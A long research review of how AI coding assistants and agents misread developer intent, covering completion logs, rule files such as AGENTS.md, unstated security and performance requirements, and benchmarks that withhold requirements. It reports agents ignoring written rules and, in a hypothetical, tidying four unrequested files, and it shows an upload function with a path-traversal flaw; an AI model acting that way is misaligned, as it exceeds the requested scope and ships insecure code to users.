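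*Cracking CodeWhisperer* offers two explanations: the students came to trust the tool, and harder tasks encouraged them to accept more help. Everybody did the easy tasks first, so the study can't separate the two. The students may also have learned to write better prompts. With ten participants, one or two heavy users could also shift the percentages. Some participants have no recorded activity for a task, possibly because the plugin failed.

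If the share of surviving lines rose because students trusted the tool more, they may have been checking the code less carefully. The share doesn't show whether the tool interpreted their intent more accurately.

The logs also show a student accepting a suggestion without endorsing it. CodeWhisperer suggested the comment "Write a program that prints your favorite color", which had nothing to do with the student's task of renaming files. The student accepted it, deleted more than half of it and used the opening words to begin their own instruction. Other students wrote comments to direct the tool and deleted them once they had the code. These deletions are not evidence of whether the tool had understood the comments.

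### Cursor users and "almost right" answers

Newer evidence covers tools that can do far more than complete a line of code. Xue, Uddin and Wang (2026), in *Developer Experiences with Cursor AI-native IDE*, analysed 14,714 user posts on Cursor's public forum from August 2023 to November 2025. GPT-5 mini labelled most of the posts by topic and all of them by sentiment. Its sentiment labels agreed with a human check 81% of the time.

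The most common topic, at 13.2% of posts, was how Cursor finds and uses context, including project documents, standing rules and earlier chats. It had more positive posts (406) and more negative posts (667) than any other topic. The negative posts include complaints about lost chats, so not all of them describe misunderstandings. Agent reliability, a smaller topic, includes poor instruction-following, and 81% of its posts were negative.

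Xue and colleagues have no category for misread intent, and a forum is a poor place to look for it because people post about crashes, bills and features that keep failing. Hardly anyone would start a discussion about a small misreading, such as a list in the wrong order, if they could fix it in ten seconds.

In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 66% of developers were frustrated by AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*. That phrase could equally describe code that misread the developer's intent, code with faults or code that missed a project convention, so it doesn't show why the code fell short.

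Stack Overflow (2026) reports that more than 87% of respondents now have some trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. The most common answer, at 48%, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", which someone sceptical of AI output could also choose. The 2025 results described trust in the tools' accuracy, so part of the rise may come from a change in the question.

Easy verification is also less protection against misreadings than against crashes. Developers can verify only the requirements they think of.

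Developers seem to know that code alone isn't enough context. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 85% chose project goals and requirements as a source of trusted context, and 73% chose code and documentation. An inline completion tool usually has access to the code but not to the project's goals.

### Where stated reasons and logs differ

Developers often pass over suggestions because of timing, according to both interviews and logs. Four students in Tan and colleagues' study said they had been typing too fast to use a completion, and fast typing was also one of the signals that predicted rejection in Al Awad and colleagues' filter.

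Survey respondents mostly blame the output for rejections, but in some of the log studies, habit and timing predicted many of them. Memory probably explains part of this difference, since a developer is likely to remember the suggestion that wasted half an hour of their time, but not the hundreds they typed past that week. But JetBrains' randomised tests also showed that the content of a completion has a large effect on acceptance, so the complaints about output aren't just faulty memory.

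Logs and interviews also differ on edits. Many of the edits in the DECODE histories were probably the next step in the work, but the students in Tan and colleagues' interviews mostly described changes as repairs. Someone who extends a correct suggestion may not think of this as changing it, so interviews can miss edits that logs count. An analyst who assumed that every logged edit was made for the reasons students gave in interviews would find far too many faults in the suggestions.

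Most of these stated reasons come from people using completion tools, and working habits have since changed. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 37% of respondents to an April 2026 survey used AI agents at work every day, up from 14% in 2025. A developer can ignore a bad completion and keep typing, but an agent that misreads a request may change several files before anyone notices. Developers may therefore give quite different reasons for rejecting an agent's work than they gave for ignoring a completion.

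## Project conventions that requests leave out

Professional developers usually add code to a project that already has its own conventions, and code that works can still be wrong for that project.

Suppose a developer at the online shop asks an agent to import customers from a spreadsheet, which gives each sign-up date in the form 03/04/2025. The agent writes this function:

```
def parse_date(text):
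    return datetime.strptime(text, "%d/%m/%Y")
```

The function correctly reads the date as 3 April and passes its tests, but the reviewer rejects it because the project already has `read_date`, which every other import uses. A developer who changes one parser may not know that the other exists. If the shop starts to accept dates written as 2025-04-03, somebody will update `read_date`, and the customer import will crash.

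The same small change could also break other conventions:

- Naming: similar functions in the project start with `read_`.
- Structure: the team keeps shared functions in one folder, and the agent put this one in the import page.
- Libraries: the team handles all dates with a particular library, and the agent used Python's built-in tools.
- Tests: the team tests every import with a sample spreadsheet, and the agent tested only the new function.
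- Size: the agent also tidied up four other files, and the team wants one change per pull request.

The agent understood what the developer wanted the code to do. It either didn't know how the team does such things or didn't check.

### Which conventions an agent can find

The agent could have found `read_date` by searching the project for "date", and the team's date library is probably listed in the project's dependencies. Conventions for naming and structure are harder to find because the agent has to compare many files. Farrag cites 2014 research that found that many conventions are unwritten and emerge within a codebase, so inferring them requires looking at the whole codebase. Agents also don't always check what a project already contains. Another study that Farrag cites found that they often missed chances to reuse existing code in the Python project crewAI.

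The most common pattern in a codebase is sometimes not the one the team wants. If the team decided last month to replace its date library, forty files may still use the old one and only two the new one. An agent that copies the majority will choose the wrong library.

Other conventions do not appear in the code, so an agent cannot learn them by reading the project's files. *Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2025) quotes a developer who forbids the agent to run a clean-up step after successful tests because the developer wants to do it personally.

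### What developers write down for agents

Developers can record conventions in a *rule file*, a text file in the project that a coding tool loads as standing instructions. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md, Cursor and Copilot have their own formats, and several agents read AGENTS.md. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found a rule file in 169 of 316 repositories that had received pull requests from coding agents.

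Jiang and Nam studied Cursor rules from 401 open-source projects. They read the rules of 30 projects line by line to develop their categories, and a language model then labelled the rest. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (*Agent READMEs*, 2025) collected 2,303 instruction files for Claude Code, Codex and Copilot from 1,925 repositories and classified 332 of them by hand. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (*Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, 2026) sampled 1,000 repositories and classified the 3,387 files they found, which came in four formats.

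| Content | Jiang and Nam | Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | Shanto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 68% (with error handling) | 75.9% | 59.1% |
| Code style | 65% | 70.8% (with other coding details) | 52.6% |
| Structure | 59% | 68.1% (architecture) | 70.7% |
| Build and run commands | 72% (with the list of tools) | 63.0% | 71.0% |
| Following existing patterns | 38% | – | – |

The first column shows percentages of projects, the others show percentages of files, and the categories only roughly match. Still, all three studies found that most files or projects cover testing, style and structure, which developers rarely spell out in a request for a feature. Shanto and colleagues found lists of things to do and avoid in 81.2% of files, more than any other content.

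A rule file can therefore record what earlier requests left out. This seems especially plausible for a developer who has no colleagues to instruct. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) found Cursor's older rule file format mainly in small projects with a single maintainer.

The way the files grow also fits this reading. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that developers had changed between 59% and 67% of the files in more than one commit, depending on the agent. Of 100 later commits that the researchers read, 66 added instructions, 32 reworded existing ones, and at most 19 removed any. Changes were typically one to three days apart. The researchers take this as a sign that developers add rules as new requirements come up in their work, since somebody debugging a prompt would make several changes in one sitting.

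Shanto and colleagues looked for what came before each change. For Copilot's files, 48.2% of updates followed a failed or heavily reviewed agent pull request within 14 days. This timing is weak evidence that developers wrote those rules to prevent the same failure from happening again. A project that receives agent pull requests every week will nearly always have had a bad one in the past fortnight, and the study doesn't compare the updates with randomly chosen dates. Updates to the other formats more often came with code changes or without any obvious trigger.

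### Why the record is incomplete

Some of the content in these files doesn't supply anything that requests left out. Jiang and Nam found general programming advice in 65% of projects, such as "Maintain module separation of concerns", which any experienced developer already knows. Developers also reuse rules from published style guides, and online collections offer ready-made templates, so a copied rule may never have been relevant to anything an agent did.

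The conventions that these files omit are harder to see. A developer is unlikely to write down a convention that agents already follow, or one that the developer follows without thinking. In the histories that Shanto and colleagues examined, the typical file also had only one author, so it may record one person's idea of the team's conventions.

Rule files in the same project can also conflict. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic from different rule files in the same project, and 62 pairs (16.1%) gave guidance that would lead agents to behave differently. In the location-tracking app Dawarich, AGENTS.md contains an instruction to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier, while CLAUDE.md requires a different tool, Biome. A researcher who read only one of these files would miss the conflict. Some such differences may be deliberate, and half of the pairs in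 the sample covered different parts of their projects.

A rule file also can't sensibly list every function that an agent might duplicate. "Reuse existing code" is a useful rule, but it doesn't identify specific functions, such as `read_date`. Reviewers often supply that detail.

### Existing code in review comments

In one project that Farrag studied, an agent changed a file called `swapParent.ts`, and the reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." The function already existed in another file, which the agent hadn't touched.

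To count such comments, Farrag wrote a program that finds the names of files, functions and other items in a review comment. It then checks whether each item existed when the contributor started work and lies outside the change. The 6.5% figure for agent pull requests comes from running it on 92,042 comments in 2,034 repositories. Some matches could be coincidences, so Farrag also looked up the same names in unrelated repositories of similar size, where only 1.1% to 1.4% of comments matched.

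The true share is probably higher than 6.5%. In a check of 600 comments, about 82% of the program's matches on agent pull requests were correct, but the program found only about 59% of the real references. Adjusting for both rates gives an estimate of roughly 9%.

Reviewers pointed to existing code more often in larger repositories. For every tenfold increase in the number of code files, the odds of such a comment rose by a factor of 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.59). If 5% of comments named existing code in a repository with 100 files, about 6.6% would do so in one with 1,000. Most of the rise occurred below about 3,000 files, and the data on larger repositories are too imprecise to show whether it continues.

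A larger project has more existing code for reviewers to mention, which may be enough to explain the rise. Another possible explanation is that an agent sees only part of a large project and so misses more of what is there. In that case, the rise should be steeper for agents than for people who know the project. Comments on human pull requests in 1,845 of the same repositories showed a similar pattern. Farrag's main comparison found a slightly steeper rise for agents, by a factor of 1.15 (interval 1.04 to 1.27), but a comparison within the same repository and month found no clear difference (1.06, interval 0.92 to 1.22).

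The comparison is weak evidence about agents working alone, because developers opened many of the agent pull requests under their own accounts. A developer who knew about `read_date` may have told the agent to use it before any reviewer saw the code.

A reviewer can also mention existing code without objecting to anything. Of the references on agent pull requests that Farrag's validation confirmed, 68% directed the contributor to look at, reuse, follow or update the item, and the rest mentioned it in passing. Farrag didn't count requests to reuse code separately, so the study can't show how often agents had written something the project already had.

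### Tests of rule files

If missing conventions cause many rejections, supplying them should help. Farrag cites a study in which adding a rule file raised the merge rate in some projects and lowered it in others. Controlled tests have mostly found no gain in the number of tasks agents complete.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) built 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written rule files. Four combinations of agent and model attempted each task with the developers' file, with a file that a language model had generated, and with no file. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and the generated ones lowered it by 2%, but neither difference was statistically significant. The generated files also increased the cost by more than 20%, because the agents explored more of the project and ran more tests.

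In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three Python projects. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a rule file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain. Khatri calculated that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point improvement.

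In both studies, a task counted as a success if the code passed hidden tests, which rarely check conventions. The agent's `parse_date` would have passed. Gloaguen and colleagues even wanted tests that any working solution would pass. That makes sense for measuring correctness, but it means a duplicate parser doesn't lower the agent's score.

Gloaguen and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the task descriptions, because many of the originals were too vague to test. The new descriptions included the expected behaviour and precise specifications, so they already contained much of the information that a rule file might otherwise have supplied.

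Khatri, who examined several runs that narrowly failed, argues instead that the agents lacked the skill to implement the change correctly and that no fact in a rule file would have helped. This is convincing for an optimisation that an agent built in full but with a bug. It's less so for a task that required the program to renew a login token before it expired, where the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri classifies this as a poor design choice, but if the prompt didn't specify when to renew the token, the agent may have misread what the developers wanted.

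The files did change how agents worked. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when a rule file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Some of that gap may come from differences between projects, but agents also used project-specific tools more with a file than without one on the same tasks. In one of Khatri's projects, the file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, though this comparison covers only a handful of tasks.

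A rule file can help an agent follow a project's conventions without helping it solve more tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the file to what an agent can't learn from the project itself, such as unusual conventions.

### Rules that agents ignore

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, directly tested whether an agent follows a written rule to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. No agent would guess this convention, and without the rule file the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions.

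With the file, which ranged from 25 to 500 lines, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the rule 60% to 68% of the time. Neither the length of the file nor the position of the rule made a detectable difference. Compliance varied more by task, from 45% when the agent reorganised an existing sidebar to 84% when it built a new button.

Compliance also tended to fall as the agent wrote more functions in a session, though not steadily. When the agent built an analytics page, it added the comment to 98% of the first few functions in component files but only 14% of the late ones. McMillan had not planned to test for this pattern and noticed it during the analysis. The exact rates may not apply to newer models, or to other conventions, since this rule is unusually simple.

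When a developer adds a missing `// @tracked` comment by hand, the edit is evidence of an unstated convention only if the project had no written rule requiring it. If it had one, the agent violated an instruction, and the edit is not evidence of misread intent. An analyst can often tell which happened by checking the rule file's version control history to see whether the rule was there when the agent wrote the code.

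That check isn't enough if the agent never loaded the file. In McMillan's experiment, Claude Code read CLAUDE.md automatically but not AGENTS.md, which McMillan had to import explicitly. A team that wrote its date convention only in AGENTS.md might think Claude Code was ignoring it.

A written rule can also be underspecified, like "Follow existing patterns from similar components" in Jiang and Nam's data. If the shop's older imports use one date function and its newer ones another, an agent could obey that rule and still misread it by choosing the function the team wants to get rid of.

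## Security, performance and maintainability left unstated

A reviewer may object when an agent adds a second date parser to a codebase, but code that is insecure, slow or hard to change often draws no reaction because it appears to do what the developer asked.

Such code fails a *non-functional requirement*. *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (2026) separates functional requirements, which specify a system's features, from non-functional ones, which describe how the system should perform its functions. Security, performance and maintainability (how easily people can change the code later) are non-functional requirements.

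Developers may leave security, performance and maintainability requirements out of a request because these apply to nearly every feature, which makes them tedious to repeat, and seem too obvious to mention. They are also easy to forget because nobody notices them until something fails.

Suppose the developer at the online shop asks an agent to "let users upload a profile picture", and the agent writes this:

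```
def save_picture(upload):
    with open("pictures/" + upload.filename, "wb") as f:
        f.write(upload.read())
```

The developer tries it with a holiday photo, sees the picture on the page and accepts the code. But the request left several things open:

| Left open | What the code allows | When somebody might notice |
|---|---|---|
| File size | A video of several gigabytes | When the disk is full |
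| File type | A web page with a harmful script in it | When another user opens it |
| Path safety | A file named `../settings.py`, which lands outside the pictures folder and could overwrite one of the shop's own files | After an attack |
| Load | Hundreds of uploads at once, each taking up memory | On the first busy day |

Until then, the logs contain an acceptance and no edits, just as they would if the code were perfect.

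Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, had Claude Code build six small web applications from descriptions that never mentioned security. The file-upload application had a path traversal flaw that let an attacker write files outside the intended folder.

### How often developers mention these requirements

*WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examines conversations from 2023 and 2024 in which ChatGPT wrote code. A language model sorted the English ones by the purpose of the first message. Only 21 conversations opened with a request about secure coding and 383 with one about optimisation, while thousands opened with a request for new code or a bug fix. These counts miss requirements mentioned in passing. For example, "Write an upload form and limit files to 5 MB" would probably count as a request for new code.

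Rule files are a natural place for requirements that apply everywhere, but most don't cover security or performance. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found security instructions in 14.8% of the files they classified and performance instructions in 14.5%. Maintenance instructions were more common, at 44.6%, although that category also includes advice on finding and fixing bugs.

Most projects have no such file. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a census that found instructions for agents in 26.3% of 22,854 popular repositories. If 14.8% of those covered security, only about 4% of all the repositories would have security instructions for agents. This is a rough estimate because the two percentages come from different samples.

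People do write such requirements down elsewhere. *GitReq* (2026) is a collection of requirements from 4,080 open-source repositories. Of these requirements, 26.1% concern security, 23.9% performance and 2.3% maintainability. But its creators were looking for requirements of this kind, so these percentages don't show how often an ordinary issue mentions them.

### Security warnings in code that developers kept

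Baumann and colleagues looked for security problems in the September 2026 version of SWE-chat, the collection of agent sessions from users of Entire. They ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns associated with known weaknesses, on each project before and after every commit, and counted the new warnings in files that the commit had changed.

| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | New warnings per 1,000 added lines |
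|---|---|---|
| The agent, nearly all of it | 41.1% | 0.47 |
| The developer and the agent | 33.9% | 0.15 |
| The developer alone | 25.0% | 0.12 |

There was about one new warning for every 2,100 lines when the agent wrote nearly all the code, compared with one for every 8,300 when the developer wrote all of it and used the agent for other things, such as explanations.

A warning doesn't prove that the code is flawed, however. A third of the new warnings came from a single rule about GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automated checks. Semgrep gives this warning when a project refers to an outside component by a version label, because the component's owner could later attach that label to different code. Some developers probably know about this risk and accept it. The published breakdown by rule doesn't separate the three groups, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from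 this rule.

The groups also did different work. Developers may let an agent write everything when they start a new web application, which offers more openings for attack than a change to documentation.

The size of the commits may matter even more. The rate for all the code was only 0.13. If that rate pools all the added lines, sessions in which the agent wrote nearly everything supplied at most about 6% of those lines, although they made up 41% of sessions. The other groups must then include some very large commits. If these contain copied libraries or generated files, as some human pull requests in AIDev did, they would make those groups' rate per line look low. The scan is therefore reasonable evidence that agents' code often contains patterns worth checking, but weak evidence that agents are four times as careless as people.

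Developers had committed all of this code, which matters more for the question of intent. They pushed back about equally often in all three groups and kept more of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly everything (65.0%) than in joint work (55.9%). An analyst who relied on objections and surviving code would have rated the group with the most warnings as equal to the others or slightly better.

Users in the ChatGPT conversations also rarely raised security. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used another code scanner and found 1,214 English conversations in which it flagged ChatGPT's code. Only six follow-up messages in those conversations were mainly about security. Some users may have fixed the code by hand or never run it, but most users probably didn't notice anything wrong.

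### Does asking for security change the code?

To test whether leaving security out of a request makes the code less safe, Andročec gave Claude Code each of the six descriptions again with a section of security requirements added. The number of confirmed problems fell from 51 to 24, and none of the remaining ones were serious. But Claude Code built each version only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

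*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) describes a later, much larger experiment in which Claude Code and Codex built 400 applications from 100 descriptions, with and without a paragraph of security requirements. The paragraph reduced scanner warnings by about a third (ratio 0.65, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.71) and worked equally well with both tools.

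The paragraph listed specific measures, such as password hashing and secure session cookies, and the agents often added logins to applications that had no users. The applications also declared roughly twice as many outside packages, which increased the number of serious warnings about those packages, even as serious warnings about the agents' own code fell by nearly half. A developer who had pasted in the paragraph just to be safe might well delete the login, and that deletion would be a reaction to a requirement the developer had stated too broadly.

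*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 programming tasks whose descriptions never mention security. It then replayed the attacks against the finished programs, so each successful attack demonstrated a flaw. The best of six models produced code that worked and withstood the attacks in 25.1% of tasks.

The researchers then added one sentence asking for secure code and repeated the tasks with four of the models. Three improved by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points, and the fourth by only 1.1. The share of programs that worked barely changed. So at least three models could write safer code than they did by default, though even the best of them still failed more than half of the tasks.

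Success also varied with the kind of flaw. Without the reminder, the six models together succeeded in 34.3% of the tasks about memory safety, where the program has to check, for example, that it doesn't write past the end of a list. They succeeded in only 0.7% of the tasks about exposing information, and the reminder hardly helped with these. Wu and colleagues point out that memory safety checks are part of writing code well, while checks against exposing information depend on a policy that the description never states.

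This distinction helps in judging intent because a missing memory check is faulty code in any project, while the shop decides whether customers may see one another's email addresses. An agent that guesses wrong about that may have misread what the developer wanted.

Not every experiment found a large benefit from security instructions. In *Broken by Default* (2026), they lowered the average share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%, but the test used just 50 prompts and older models such as GPT-4o. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that a general security hint helped all three agents tested, yet they still wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. A developer who asks for security may therefore still get code that repeats the project's existing weaknesses.

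### Speed and design

There is less direct evidence on performance. Wu and colleagues' security experts examined 20 failed attempts by the model Qwen3.8-Max and found programs that froze, as well as display code whose running time grew with the square of the input's size. If a page built with such code took a hundredth of a second for 100 customers, it would take 100 seconds for 10,000, so a developer who tried it only with a short list would have no reason to object.

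In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) studied design quality by building ten applications with Cursor, averaging almost 17,000 lines each. In manual checks, the applications scored 91% on average for doing what their descriptions required. Two code scanners still reported 1,305 and 3,193 design issues, most commonly duplicated code, overly complex code and very long functions. The study shows that applications can mostly work as described and still have many design issues, but it has no human-written versions for comparison, so it doesn't show that people would have done better.

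Reviewers don't necessarily object to poor design either. Kashif and colleagues cite a study in which agents' pull requests contained more redundant code than human ones, yet reviewers' comments on them were more often neutral or positive. METR's maintainers often rejected working code for its quality, but they had to examine each change and give a verdict. Some developers do express concern about design when asked. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) surveyed 137 practitioners, 30 of whom wanted assistants to respect a project's architecture and conventions.

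### Wanted but unsaid, or never considered

The developer may have left safety unmentioned in the request for profile pictures because they took safe uploads for granted, in which case the agent misread their intent. But if the developer never thought about safety, the code is still dangerous, but the agent didn't misread anything.

For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers about security, and 14 of them then did a programming task with an AI agent. According to the abstract, all 14 left security out of their first prompt (a later passage says 12), although they had just been talking about it. Only two later found a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned.

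One of these two engineers saw immediately that the agent's code would let any user change another user's profile, and said the missing check had to go in. The engineer evidently expected the check without having asked for it. The other engineer asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it mentioned attacks that overload a server. The engineer admitted, "to be honest, I didn't think of" those.

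The remaining 12 either didn't check for security or were satisfied with code that had unaddressed flaws. That could mean they had no security requirement in mind, but the task was only an exercise. One engineer was happy with the result in the study but said that "in actual job life, I wouldn't be".

As with the sort by name, asking developers beforehand would help to separate the two readings. It would be better to ask about outcomes, with questions such as "May a customer's upload replace one of the shop's own files?", than about security in general or specific techniques. A developer who has never heard of path attacks can still answer "Of course not", and that intent existed before the question. Almost everybody would say yes to "Do you want this to be secure?", and "Should the code sanitise file paths?" tests whether they know the technique.

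Requirements for file size and load are less clear-cut, because any limit has drawbacks and developers would choose different limits. Researchers could ask developers to list everything that would make them reject the code before mentioning security or speed, since a specific question can introduce a requirement the developer didn't have.

A developer's reaction after the fact is weaker evidence. Most people will fix a vulnerability once someone shows it to them, whether or not they had thought about it before. Some will leave it because they are building a prototype that only they will use, so the scanner's warning doesn't indicate a mismatch.

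When nobody asked the developer in advance what they wanted, older records can sometimes indicate it. If the developer had already put a size limit and a path check on the shop's product photos, they very likely wanted both for profile pictures too.

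## Experiments that withhold part of the request

The existing size limit on the shop's product photos is only a clue to what the developer wanted for profile pictures. In an experiment, researchers can remove the guesswork by deciding the intent in advance. They write down each requirement for the output and a way to check it. They give a model the whole list in some runs, leave part of it out in others, and apply the same checks to the results.

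Suppose one requirement is that the customer page sorts by surname. With the full request, a model gets this right in 90 of 100 runs. When the request mentions only "name", it gets it right in 55. The 10 failures with the full request can't be due to missing information, so they must be bugs or instruction violations. The shorter request leads to 45 failures, and the additional 35 are due to the missing detail. A changed goal can't explain any of these failures, because the checks stay the same.

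These experiments measure what an omission costs, but not how often developers make it, because the researchers choose what to leave out.

### Requirements that models fill in

Yang and colleagues tested 60 requirements in this way, 20 for each of three tasks. The tasks were explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products, so none required the models to write code. Each prompt included 10 of a task's 20 requirements, rotated so that every requirement appeared in half the prompts. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, all now old.

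Accuracy was 22.6% lower on average when the prompt left a requirement out, but the effect varied widely. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, so stating it could barely have improved accuracy. They did this most often for requirements about format (70.7%), such as starting with a summary, and much less often for conditional ones (22.9%), such as warning about the weather.

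Unstated requirements were also less stable. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy after an update, almost twice the share for stated ones. Rejections could therefore rise after an update even if developers asked for and wanted the same things, because the new version has different defaults.

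Stating every requirement in a request can replace some misreadings with instruction violations. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but with 19 requirements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 85.0% and Llama's to 79.7%. In an extra test on building websites, the researchers took a prompt that Cursor users had shared and searched automatically for the requirements worth keeping. The new prompt was 72% shorter, and average accuracy rose slightly, from 44% to 47%.

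### Vague descriptions of programming tasks

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) provides newer evidence on writing code. It used three collections of Python problems, including versions that other researchers had deliberately made vaguer, and kept the original tests. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed these tests in a single attempt.

| Problems | Original description | Vaguer description |
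|---|---|---|
| MBPP (beginners' exercises), requirement left out | 79.7% | 39.1% |
| MBPP, ambiguous wording | 79.7% | 44.0% |
| HumanEval (short functions) | 92.9% | 87.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (competition problems) | 30.8% | 28.5% |

The descriptions in HumanEval and LiveCodeBench include example inputs and expected outputs, which partly make up for the vague wording. The size of the drop on MBPP is weak evidence of the model's competence, because even a reasonable guess fails the tests if it differs from what the original description meant.

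### The same wrong reading every time

Several research teams have tried to detect unclear requests by having a model write multiple programs for the same request and running them on the same inputs. If the programs behave differently, the tool treats the request as unclear and can ask the developer a question. Otherwise, it treats the request as clear.

Richter and Papadakis tested this assumption by generating up to ten programs per task with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. One original MBPP task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude consistently wrote code that returned the largest number, whole or decimal, but the tests required the largest whole number. Since the programs agreed, a tool that relied on agreement would have returned the wrong code without asking for clarification.

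Such unanimous failures occurred in 10% to 16% of the original MBPP tasks, depending on the model, and in 23% to 55% of the vaguer versions. They were also common on LiveCodeBench, at 18% to 32%, but making those descriptions vaguer had almost no effect. Many of the unanimous failures there probably occurred because the problems were hard, not because the model misread them.

Agreement is a poor sign of a clear request because all the programs come from the same model. Suppose a model given "sort the customers by name" sorts by first name 95% of the time. Ten programs will all sort by first name about 60% of the time (0.95^10), even though the request is ambiguous. If the model were evenly split between first and last name, all ten would agree only about 0.2% of the time. The test therefore works best when the model has no strong default, and fails when it has one that differs from what the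 developer wants.

More samples help, but the number needed rises quickly. Richter and Papadakis calculate that it would take about 300 programs per task to be 95% confident that any other reading has less than a 1% chance of appearing. Even then, the model could almost never produce the reading the developer wants.

The researchers also simulated a tool that asks questions when the programs disagree, with a language model answering as the user. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, this raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, still far below the 75.8% it reached with the original descriptions. In 23% of tasks, the tool returned a wrong program without asking anything. Some of its questions were about the wrong thing, because it based them on differences between the model's own programs. For example, if every program sorts by first name and they differ only in how they treat accents,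 the tool will ask about accents even if the user wanted to sort by last name.

These problems were small, self-contained functions, and the vagueness was artificial. But the result suggests that repeating a prompt unchanged, as some developers at Google did, may often produce the same misreading.

### Requests revealed piece by piece

Developers often supply missing details later in the conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this works as well as stating them at the start. The researchers cut 600 task descriptions into pieces. GPT-4o-mini played the user, giving the general goal first and then at most one more piece per message. For the shop, the messages might be "write a function that sorts customers", "use the surname" and "put people without one last".

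Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than with the full description. On the Python tasks, GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6% to 72.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97.4% to 68.1%. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting the descriptions had lost little information.

Missing information can't explain these failures, because a conversation ended only when the model had solved the task or the user had revealed every piece of the request. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to write a complete solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on that solution when the missing details arrived. Results also became less consistent, with an average gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same task. In a test on four of the tasks, a final message that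 restated everything raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, still below the 93.0% it scored when given the full description at the start.

In real conversations, a single omission can lead to several corrections if the tool guesses wrong and then keeps parts of that guess after the developer has explained what they meant. An analyst who counted every correction as a new misreading would then count the same misreading more than once.

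Laban and colleagues acknowledge that revealing one small piece of the request per message is an extreme case. However, when they varied the number of pieces for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting the request in two was enough to make the results much less reliable.

Newer models do somewhat better. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss fell to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found losses of 14 to 22 percentage points for five models, and the results for code depended heavily on the model.

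Models also do worse when users change their goals. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested models up to GPT-5.5 with simulated users who also revised details or switched to a different question. On maths problems, accuracy fell steadily as users made more changes, even though they stated each one. In a small trial of 11 coding tasks, *SWE-DIVE* (2026) found that agents broke working code more often when the user's requirements were changing or unconstrained.

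### Coding agents with simulated users

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in METR's review, assumes that the agent receives a sound description of the task. *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that agents could solve 97% of the benchmark's tasks by September 2026. In several newer benchmarks, a language model plays the developer and reveals requirements during the work.

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal et al., 2026) took 75 tasks from three existing benchmarks and ran each both with the full description and with a simulated user. The simulated user starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's code and adds requirements a few at a time. The researchers modelled its style on a common type of user in SWE-chat, a senior developer who writes short, critical messages. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks with the full description and 26.7% with the simulated user. GPT-5.5 solved 48.0% with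 the full description and 24.7% with the simulated user.

Misread intent seems to account for a small part of these failures. A language model labelled the causes of 287 failed runs, and misinterpretations and bad assumptions made up about 14% of the labels. Bugs made up about a third, as did forgotten requirements, which count as instruction violations. Another 12% were faults in the benchmark, where the simulated user never mentioned a necessary requirement. The labels don't show what caused the drop, because they also cover tasks that the agent would have failed anyway.

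Agents could also recover some of the withheld information from the project. In one task, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash received the same brief message about importing authors into a library catalogue. After exploring the code, GPT-5.5 wrote a plan that scored 96 out of 100 for covering the hidden goals, while Gemini's scored 19.

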